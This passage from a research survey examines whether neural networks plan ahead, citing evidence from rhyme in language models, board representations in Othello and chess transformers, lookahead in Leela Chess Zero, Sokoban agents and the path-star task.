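Larger models generally rhyme more often and score higher on measures of backward planning. Within each Gemma family, whether a model uses the line break also seems to depend on size, since Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B use it but the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 12B do not. This pattern does not hold across families. Llama-3.1-70B does not use the line break, although it has more than seven times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B.

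The rhyme becomes easier to read at the line break as models grow, in all three families that Ma and Rui tested. In Gemma-3, the advantage of a probe at the line break over one at the first token of the second line rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. But Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B don't use the information that can be read there. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains the difference. The way Gemma-3 splits text into tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models split it the same way.

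Comparisons between model families also depend on steering strength. Jacopin measured the length of the kind of vector Maar and colleagues used and found it was 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B but 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier adds a much larger vector in Gemma. Patching avoids this problem because it inserts a state that the model itself produced, and the patching results show the same contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other large models.

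Haiku is hard to place in this pattern because Anthropic has not published its size. Jacopin estimates that it is roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than the small models. It is not yet known how small a model can be and still show the whole Haiku result, including features for particular words at the line break.

Haiku is a tuned model, so results from it cannot show whether it learned to plan from text prediction or from tuning. Maar and colleagues tested both the base and the tuned version of every model except Qwen3-32B. The tuned versions rhymed more often and tended to score higher on the planning measures. But the base versions also passed the regeneration test, and steering at the line break worked in both versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. Training on text prediction is therefore enough to produce this kind of rhyme planning, even if tuning strengthens it.

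Tuned models may score higher on the planning measures partly because they are better at detecting that a rhyme is due. These measures all rise with how often a model rhymes, so a model that does not treat the prompt as verse will score badly. Jacopin found that the base model Gemma 2 2B never rhymed after a single line but rhymed 78 per cent of the time after an opening couplet. The model could evidently rhyme, but it needed a prompt that was more clearly verse.

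Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning appears late because it is hard to learn. The circuits for articles and couplets are different, so a model may have to learn to plan for each separately, and simpler improvements may reduce its loss first. Teacher forcing may further weaken the pressure to plan, because the model never has to continue its own badly prepared lines. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output might increase that pressure.

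## What do networks trained on game records know about the board?

Researchers who study rhyme have to guess what a model might be tracking. In board games, the rules determine the exact position after every move, so researchers can compare that position with what they read from a network. Small transformers trained only on lists of moves represent the board quite accurately. Such a representation is called a *world model*, which *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) defines as an internal state whose changes roughly match those in the hidden state of the process behind the data. However, representing the current position is not the same as planning a move.

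### Othello from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

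An Othello game record lists only the squares that the players chose. It shows which squares are occupied, but a disc can change colour several times, so working out its current colour requires applying the rules to the moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer of the same general design as GPT-2, to predict the next move in games of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The network received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games between human players, many of them in championships.

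On new games, the move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games, 5.17 per cent after training on human games, and 93.29 per cent with no training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

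Checking only whether the network's most likely move is legal is a lenient test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured how much probability the network trained on random games gives to illegal moves. It was low for most of the game but reached 7.1 per cent at move 58.

### Reading the position

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20 per cent at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer did far better. At the seventh layer, its error rate was 1.7 per cent on the network trained on random games and 26.2 per cent on the untrained one. The untrained network's hidden states also carry information about the moves, so if the probe itself had computed the position from the moves, it should have done well on both networks.

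Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because the network represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of them correctly.

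To see why the labels matter so much, suppose one direction in the hidden state has the value +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. On Black's turns +1 means black, but on White's turns it means white. A linear colour probe has to give the direction the same weight on every turn, so any weight that improves its predictions on Black's turns worsens them on White's. A non-linear probe can avoid this problem by also using whose turn it is. Encoding discs relative to the current player suits the network's task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

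Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer collect the moves played so far, and from this a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some heads attend to only one player's moves. The network also represents which discs have just changed colour.

The network cannot update the board one move at a time as a person would, because that could take 60 sequential steps and it has only eight layers. At each move, it has to work out the board from all the moves so far, with help from what lower layers computed at earlier moves. A very small network can do some of this. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), other researchers found a linear representation of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, though the representation became stronger with depth.

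### Changing the position

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board that the probes read by changing that board inside the network. They picked a square and adjusted the hidden state until the probe's output showed a different disc there, without changing the list of moves. They had to repeat the adjustment at each layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers partly restored the original disc. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

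The adjustment reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, scored against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it must have applied something like a general rule to the altered squares.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the linear probe's direction to the hidden state. The predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors when they changed an opponent's disc to the current player's, and 0.02 when they erased a disc. This is strong evidence that the network's representation of the board influences the moves it predicts.

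The network seems to use both its internal representation of the board and some shortcuts to predict moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right, and this becomes more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves.

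### Chess, and the strength of the players

Random games do not reflect player skill, so Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks read and predicted the written moves one character at a time. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched any game in the training data by the tenth turn.

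Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 74.7 per cent when applied to an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the hidden state to remove a piece that the network was about to move, but left the written game unchanged. After this edit, 92 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, up from about 41 per cent.

Karvonen also looked for the players' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, in the network. A probe could tell games with White rated below 1550 from those with White rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. A player's strength helps predict the next move because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position.

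The network's estimate of the players' skill also affects how well it plays. When games began with 20 random moves, its score against Stockfish fell from about 70 per cent to 16.7 per cent. A probe classified 99.4 per cent of these openings as played by weak players. Karvonen then computed a vector for high skill, the average difference between the network's hidden states in strong players' games and in weak players' games. Adding this vector to the hidden states raised the score to 43.2 per cent. In games from the normal starting position, the same method raised the score only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent.

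Most likely, the random moves made the game look like one between beginners, so the network predicted beginners' moves even though it could have produced better ones. Next-token training rewards such predictions. A system that chose its moves to win would have no reason to play worse just because the opening looked amateurish.

### Different models, similar representations

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven families of models, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language did not help, and with fewer games it often made results worse.

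Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by looking for a linear map from one model's final hidden states to another's. After this alignment, the average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. They consider this stronger evidence for a shared world model than the earlier probes.

This comparison is weaker evidence for two reasons. First, the models had seen only 20,000 games, and on random games such models still chose illegal moves 24 to 38 per cent of the time, so they did not share an accurate command of the game. Second, the models read the same lists of moves, so their hidden states could be alike because they encode the same recent moves or stage of the game. Comparing different records that lead to the same board would separate these possibilities.

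Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row, to test longer-term planning. Error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, even for models trained on all the random games. The rise is hard to interpret. If a model adds its first move to the record before choosing the second, each choice is an ordinary next-move prediction, so two error rates below 0.1 per cent should give a total below 0.2 per cent. In any case, a player can make two legal moves in a row without planning the second.

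### Where the world model fails

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without encoding anything about the position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which is a legal choice until it holds 1,000 discs. A network that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of one seventh would still choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

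They therefore test longer continuations. If two records lead to the same board, a network with a sound world model should accept the same continuations after both. If the records lead to different boards, it should accept at least one continuation after one record that it rejects after the other.

Li and colleagues trained one Othello network on random games and another on human games. The first did well on both tests, but the second failed to treat most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves. The first network still produced almost perfect games, while the second failed immediately.

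They found a similar contrast in networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys. But when the researchers replaced a random 10 per cent of its turns with other valid ones, only 8 per cent of its routes were valid. For a network trained on random walks, 97 per cent of routes were still valid when the researchers replaced half of its turns. Even this network had no coherent map, since it recognised only about half the cases in which two routes had led to the same place.

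Networks therefore seem to learn the rules better from random data than from purposeful data, probably because random data covers situations that sensible players and drivers avoid. The amount of data also matters. Li and colleagues had far fewer human games than random ones, and Karvonen trained on 16 million human chess games partly to test whether the smaller dataset had caused their poor results.

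More training data makes illegal moves rarer but does not eliminate them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and tested them against an adversary that chose whichever legal move led the network to give the most probability to some illegal reply. Against an ordinary next-token predictor trained on 16 million Lichess games, the adversary forced an illegal move in about 39 per cent of games, and in 86 per cent when the games began with 60 random moves. None of the 24 networks was reliable, although those with the most training data chose legal moves more than 99.7 per cent of the time in normal tests.

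Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of these networks the board has no causal role in predicting the next move. Their adversary was much less successful when it chose moves to make a board probe go wrong. Changes to the hidden state that would improve the probe's reading were almost unrelated to changes that would improve the next prediction.

Karvonen and Balogh and Jelasity examined different layers, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the network has finished computing its move. By then, the board could already have shaped the move and have no further effect. Karvonen changed the network's representation of the board mainly in the middle layers, where it could still affect the move. The adversary's results do show that the networks fail to apply the board reliably. In the Lichess network, about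 four fifths of the illegal moves produced by attacking the probe were illegal even on the board that the probe read.

### Different boards with the same legal moves

The network trained on random Othello games passed Vafa and colleagues' first tests, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later found a weakness in similar networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small number of examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to games that have reached the same position, and should not systematically confuse different positions.

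Networks of all five architectures did poorly. Training on Othello hardly changed how consistently the transformer treated identical boards (0.703, against 0.708 without that training), and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart (0.624, against 0.843). The networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves.

In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the whole board. The boards they produced often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

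This doesn't refute the earlier probing results, because a network can represent a square without using that information when it learns a new task. The labelling test may also be too strict. Two boards that differ by one disc will have similar hidden states even in a network that represents every square perfectly, so a few examples may not teach it to label them differently. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, which could partly explain why the network confuses them.

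Rofin and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing squares on the same board. They trained their own network on random games and used linear probes to read both the squares that affect which moves are legal next and the squares that do not. The probes read the squares that affect legal moves better at every layer, and the difference grew in later layers.

Their division of the training gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts explains the difference. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for how much each part contributed to the representation of a square over the whole of training:

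| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The loss on the next move directly trains the network to represent the squares that determine which moves are legal. It has no clear effect on the other squares, which the network learns only because they matter at later positions or in other games. The state of these other squares can therefore be read from the network, but less well.

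For squares that don't matter yet, sharing contributed more than pre-caching did. Much of what the network represents about these squares therefore seems to be a by-product of computations that are useful elsewhere. Training seems to have shaped a smaller part for use later in the same game.

### Why a board is not a plan

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates the board and a constraint on which moves are legal. Neither part selects a move. Planning also requires a way to choose among legal moves based on what they lead to, and the experiments on Othello-GPT showed no sign that the network has one.

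Training on random Othello games did not reward the network for looking ahead. Black has four legal first moves. If each is equally likely to be played, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.25, for an average loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Knowing which move leads to a win cannot reduce that loss, because winning moves are no more likely to be played than the others. The same is true at every later turn.

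(This assumes that each legal move was equally likely, as Nanda and colleagues state. Li and colleagues describe their method as drawing uniformly from all complete games. Taken literally, that would favour moves with more possible continuations, and a predictor would gain from estimating how many there are.)

The board carries information about later tokens, though this is lookahead only in the weakest sense. Almost all the random games last the full 60 moves, so after 50 moves the last ten will normally fill the ten empty squares. Someone who knows which squares are empty can guess the move five turns ahead correctly about one time in ten, compared with one in 60 for someone who doesn't. A probe trained to predict later moves would therefore beat a naive baseline even if the network had never computed any future moves.

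Othello-GPT represents the current position and calculates the effects of moves already in the record. Planning could start from this world model, but the model does not amount to forward or backward planning. To look ahead, the network would also have to calculate the effects of moves that nobody has played, and then let the results affect its choice. Changing a disc in its internal representation of the board changes which moves it treats as legal, but no experiment found a representation of a particular later move that led the network to choose earlier moves to prepare for it.

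A network can also produce output that looks planned without having a good world model. The taxi network trained on shortest routes almost always found the best way to its destination, but its map was so poor that it failed after a few unexpected turns. The Othello network trained on random games had a much better world model, but no goal to plan toward.

Human players do plan, so a network could predict a strong player's next move better if it also worked out the likely follow-up. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the move predicted by the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the discs that made it legal, while in the network trained on human games it also depended on many discs elsewhere on the board. This suggests sensitivity to strategy, but those discs are still part of the present position, and a player can learn that corner squares are valuable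 and take one without thinking about later moves. Karvonen's probes likewise read the current board and the strength of the players. To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers have to look for a representation of later moves and test whether changing it alters the move the network makes now.

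## Do chess networks consider moves that have not been played?

At least one strong chess network does, in difficult puzzles. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero represents the move it should make on its next turn and uses that representation to choose its current move. It is less clear whether this amounts to search. Leela's training also differs from text prediction, which limits what this finding can show about language models.

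### A network trained to match a search

Leela is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses these results to explore lines of play. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and kept only the *policy network*, which reads one board and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. A bot that plays without search, using a slightly smaller policy network, has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

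The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Each of its 64 positions represents a square of the board and can attend to all the others. The score for a move depends on the final hidden states of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

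According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), Leela plays against itself and runs a search before every move. Its policy network then learns to predict what share of the search's visits went to each move. The loss is cross-entropy, as in text prediction, but the targets already contain the results of looking ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues reran this search on chess puzzles, it typically made more than 800 visits per position.

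Unlike Karvonen's network, which learned to predict human moves, Leela can lower its loss by approximating a search. Evidence of lookahead in Leela can therefore show that a transformer can learn to look ahead within a single pass, but not that predicting text teaches it to do so.

Leela also cannot benefit from pre-caching, because it keeps nothing from one turn to the next. A representation of a later move can help only by improving the network's output for the current position. For the same reason, the representation can bring about the later move only by changing the next board the network reads, so Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition hardly applies.

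### A knight sacrifice on g6

Players can handle many positions without calculating ahead, so Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that seemed to require it. Each puzzle has one winning first move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. The third move, or follow-up, is the first player's second move.

The researchers kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's winning moves a probability of at least 50 per cent and a tiny network with 390,000 parameters gave each of them no more than 10 per cent. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

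In one position, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

To find out where Leela stores the information it needs, the researchers altered the board slightly so that the knight move no longer works. They tried many small changes, such as adding a pawn, and picked one that greatly lowered the probability Leela gave the move but barely affected the tiny network. In this puzzle, the change was on h6. They then patched hidden states from the altered board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

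In an early layer, the replacement had the most effect at h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it had the most effect at h4, where the rook will land on White's next turn, and in the late layers at g6, where the knight lands.

The other puzzles showed the same progression. At layer 10, patching the follow-up's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

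One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, had a much larger effect than any other. It often attends from the landing square of the first move to that of the follow-up, which in the example would carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight between these two squares to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

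Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after it has moved. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they stopped the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from carrying information out of its landing square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

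Finally, a probe used Leela's hidden states and the landing square of the first move to predict the landing square of the follow-up. Its accuracy peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network.

The random network is a weak baseline, because a probe could guess the follow-up just from a trained network's representation of attacks and threats on the current board. A probe on the tiny network, which fails these puzzles, would be a stricter comparison. The 92 per cent applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line. The interventions are better evidence, because they show that Leela's choice depends on information at the square where a piece has yet to land.

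### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of current move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is weak.

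The effects depend heavily on the type of puzzle. They are strongest when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved and the player then moves to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. They are weakest when the player's next move is to the square the opponent has just moved to. The head in layer 12 appears to respond to the first pattern whether it occurs at the start of a line or several moves later. This head also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that do not.

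In 83 per cent of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47 per cent before selection. Their averages therefore mainly describe sacrifices and may not generalise to other puzzles. When Cruz looked separately at three-move puzzles in which the opponent replies on a different square, no single attention head had a strong effect.

Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play at a time, so Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two promising lines. Patching the square where one line's follow-up move lands often made the other line's first move more likely. The head in layer 12 seemed to carry information within each line separately.

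Leela evidently represents more than one possible future, but this does not show that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so disrupting the computation that supports one move automatically makes the others more likely. The network could score each move separately, with the moves compared only when those scores are converted to probabilities.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reported similar findings for a newer Leela network, BT4. They broke its attention and feedforward blocks into features and found the 100 that most affected each of the two leading moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, but the low overlap fits a network that scores each move separately at least as well as it fits a search that compares lines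 of play.

### Correct moves that later layers override

Leela sometimes computes a winning line but plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues found these cases by reading a move from the network after every layer, with the contributions of all later layers switched off. In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move highest but the final layer did not. They call these *forgotten* puzzles.

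They then applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to find difficult forgotten puzzles. They also required Leela to give more than 50 per cent to each of the player's later moves once the line had begun, as evidence that it could handle the continuation. The table compares these puzzles with ones that Leela solved:

| | Solved | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best probe accuracy for the follow-up | 90% | 79% |
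| Median probability of the correct move, next-to-last layer | 47% | 26% |
| Median probability of the correct move, final layer | 80% | 16% |
| Average share of search visits to the correct move | 95% | 93% |

Patching gave similar patterns in both groups, though the effects were somewhat smaller in the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also removed the attention weight between the two landing squares in forgotten puzzles where patching had found lookahead and the next-to-last layer still favoured the correct move. In 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, that layer then no longer ranked the move first. Lookahead therefore contributed to at least some of the answers that the final layer rejected.

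The last row of the table rules out a wrong training target as the explanation. The search used in training gave the correct move the most visits in 99.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the loss would have rewarded the correct move.

Sandmann and colleagues instead attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. From earlier to later layers, the network's choices shift from creating threats towards reducing the opponent's threats. This preference probably serves the network well in ordinary games.

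To test this explanation, they computed a direction in the hidden states that controls how much the network favours reducing the opponent's threats. Steering against this direction shortly before the final layer recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before.

This is good evidence that a bias towards safety affects the choice, but it doesn't show that steering works by stopping the network from overriding an answer it had already found. The solutions are mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, so a general push towards risk should help whether or not the network had found the answer. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

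### Search, stored patterns or something between?

A search generates several lines of play, evaluates where each one leads and picks the first move of the best. A stored pattern links an arrangement of pieces on the current board directly to a move. For example, a network might have learned to sacrifice a knight whenever a rook can exploit the opening this creates. To apply that rule, it would need information about the rook's landing square, h4, so patching that square would have an effect even if the network never worked out what follows the sacrifice. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

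The forgotten puzzles are evidence against a complete search, because a program that chose moves by searching would not give up a forced checkmate for a quiet move. Lin and colleagues found an even simpler failure, in a position where a search one move deep would have found checkmate. BT4 gave the checkmating move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranked a pawn capture above it. When they suppressed a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 per cent.

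A library of fixed positions is no better an explanation, because the heads that follow piece movements appear to apply general rules from squares that the pieces have not reached, and similar mechanisms work for nearer and more distant moves. The evidence best fits an explanation between the two, in which the network calculates the consequences of certain familiar kinds of move sequence and adds the result to its other judgements about the position.

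Tests of behaviour can rule out simple memory but little else. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator on three million chess puzzles to mark the best move on a picture of the board. They then removed or shifted one piece and used the chess program Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. The model kept its original move in 94.7 per cent of cases where that move was still best, but in only 35.9 per cent of cases where another move was now better. For copying the answer from the most similar training position, the figures were 36.2 and 32.1 per cent, so copying hardly distinguished between the two kinds of case.

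The model's accuracy was 68 per cent on puzzles that Stockfish solves at its shallowest setting and 48 per cent on those that need a depth of two or three. It stayed near 40 per cent on deeper puzzles, even those that need a depth of 10 to 30. If the model were searching to a fixed depth, its accuracy should drop more sharply past that depth. But Stockfish's depth is only a rough guide to how far another system must look, and a model relying on a rich enough set of patterns could produce the same results.

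Evidence from inside the network would be more decisive. Researchers would have to find where the network generates a sequence of moves, where it evaluates the resulting position, and where that evaluation makes the first move more likely or rules it out. They could then change the evaluation of one sequence, leaving everything else intact, and see whether the network chooses a different move. Nobody has done this for Leela, but researchers have come close in a simpler game.

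### Networks that plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies learned from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. They are *recurrent*, meaning they apply the same layers repeatedly and carry their hidden states from one move to the next.

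Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and have them influence its actions. Their probes predicted the network's planned routes for the player and the boxes, and became more accurate when the network had extra rounds of computation before its first move. Adding the probes' directions to the hidden states made the player take a longer route than usual in 90 to 99 per cent of test levels, depending on the layer. The evidence for evaluation was weaker because it came from examples in which the network replaced a blocked route with a better one.

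*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a related network has a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced much of the algorithm in the weights. Parts of the hidden state mark the direction in which a box will move from each square. The network extends these marks forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both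 routes stayed active.

This is much closer to search than anything researchers have found in Leela, although the network does not score complete routes by length. It tends to take the shorter route because that one connects to the target first. Recurrence also gives the network an advantage, since it can reuse the same weights to extend a plan by another step. Leela runs its 15 layers only once, so it has to calculate any longer line within the layers that remain.

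## On which tasks does next-token training fail to produce lookahead?

Leela learned from the results of a search and the Sokoban networks learned from rewards, but a network trained only to predict the next token has neither. On a very simple path-finding task called *path-star*, such a network usually fails to look ahead, even though doing so would greatly lower its loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task and presented it as evidence of a basic flaw in next-token training. In later experiments, next-token training succeeded on the task, but only under certain conditions, and it often needed a lot of data.

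### One hard step in a star-shaped graph

A path-star graph has one start node with several arms of equal length leading away from it. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The prompt lists the nine links in random order (9 → 1, 10 → 6, 8 → 2 and so on), then names the start (4) and the goal (7). The model has to write the path 4, 8, 2, 7. Every graph has new random labels, so the model cannot memorise the answers.

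The puzzle is easy to solve backwards, because only 2 leads to 7 and only 8 leads to 2. But the model has to write the path forwards. Three nodes follow the start, and to choose the right one, the model must already have traced the path back from the goal.

Only that first step needs lookahead. Under teacher forcing, when the model has to predict 2, its input already contains the correct 8, so the model can find the link that begins with 8 and copy the other end. It can get from 2 to 7 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

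A model that has learned only to copy has almost no loss on 2 and 7. On 8 it has to guess among three arms, for a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Lookahead would remove that loss, so training rewards it, but only when the model carries out the complete procedure. A model that traces the first link back correctly but gets the second wrong does no better than one that guesses.

Suppose an answer takes four lookups and the network could learn any of ten operations for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations would lower the loss, so the loss doesn't show which of the others are nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue similarly that the search grows exponentially with the length of the path. But they note that a network that tends to reuse one operation at every step, as this task requires, has only ten possibilities to try.

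### Three ways of training on the same graphs

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large is a 36-layer transformer already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba is a recurrent network. The table shows the percentage of paths that each got entirely right. Paths have five nodes, including the start, except in the last column, where they have 20:

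| Training | Network | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 2 long arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 49.2 |
| Ordinary | Mamba | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 48.7 |
| True path hidden | GPT-Mini | 99.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True path hidden | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0 |
| True path hidden | Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
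| Path written backwards | GPT-Mini | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Path written backwards | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Path written backwards | Mamba | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 96.2 |

With ordinary training, every network did about as well as one that picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. To check that the networks were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the start as the first step. The networks then followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

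In the second method, *teacherless training*, copies of a meaningless token replaced the true path in the input. The network had to predict every node from the graph alone, so it couldn't copy along the path. This is harder to learn, and where the table shows zero, the network had usually failed to fit even its training examples. But GPT-2 Large solved graphs with up to ten arms. On the five-arm graphs it learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. Hiding the path made predicting the later nodes an easier version of the hard step.

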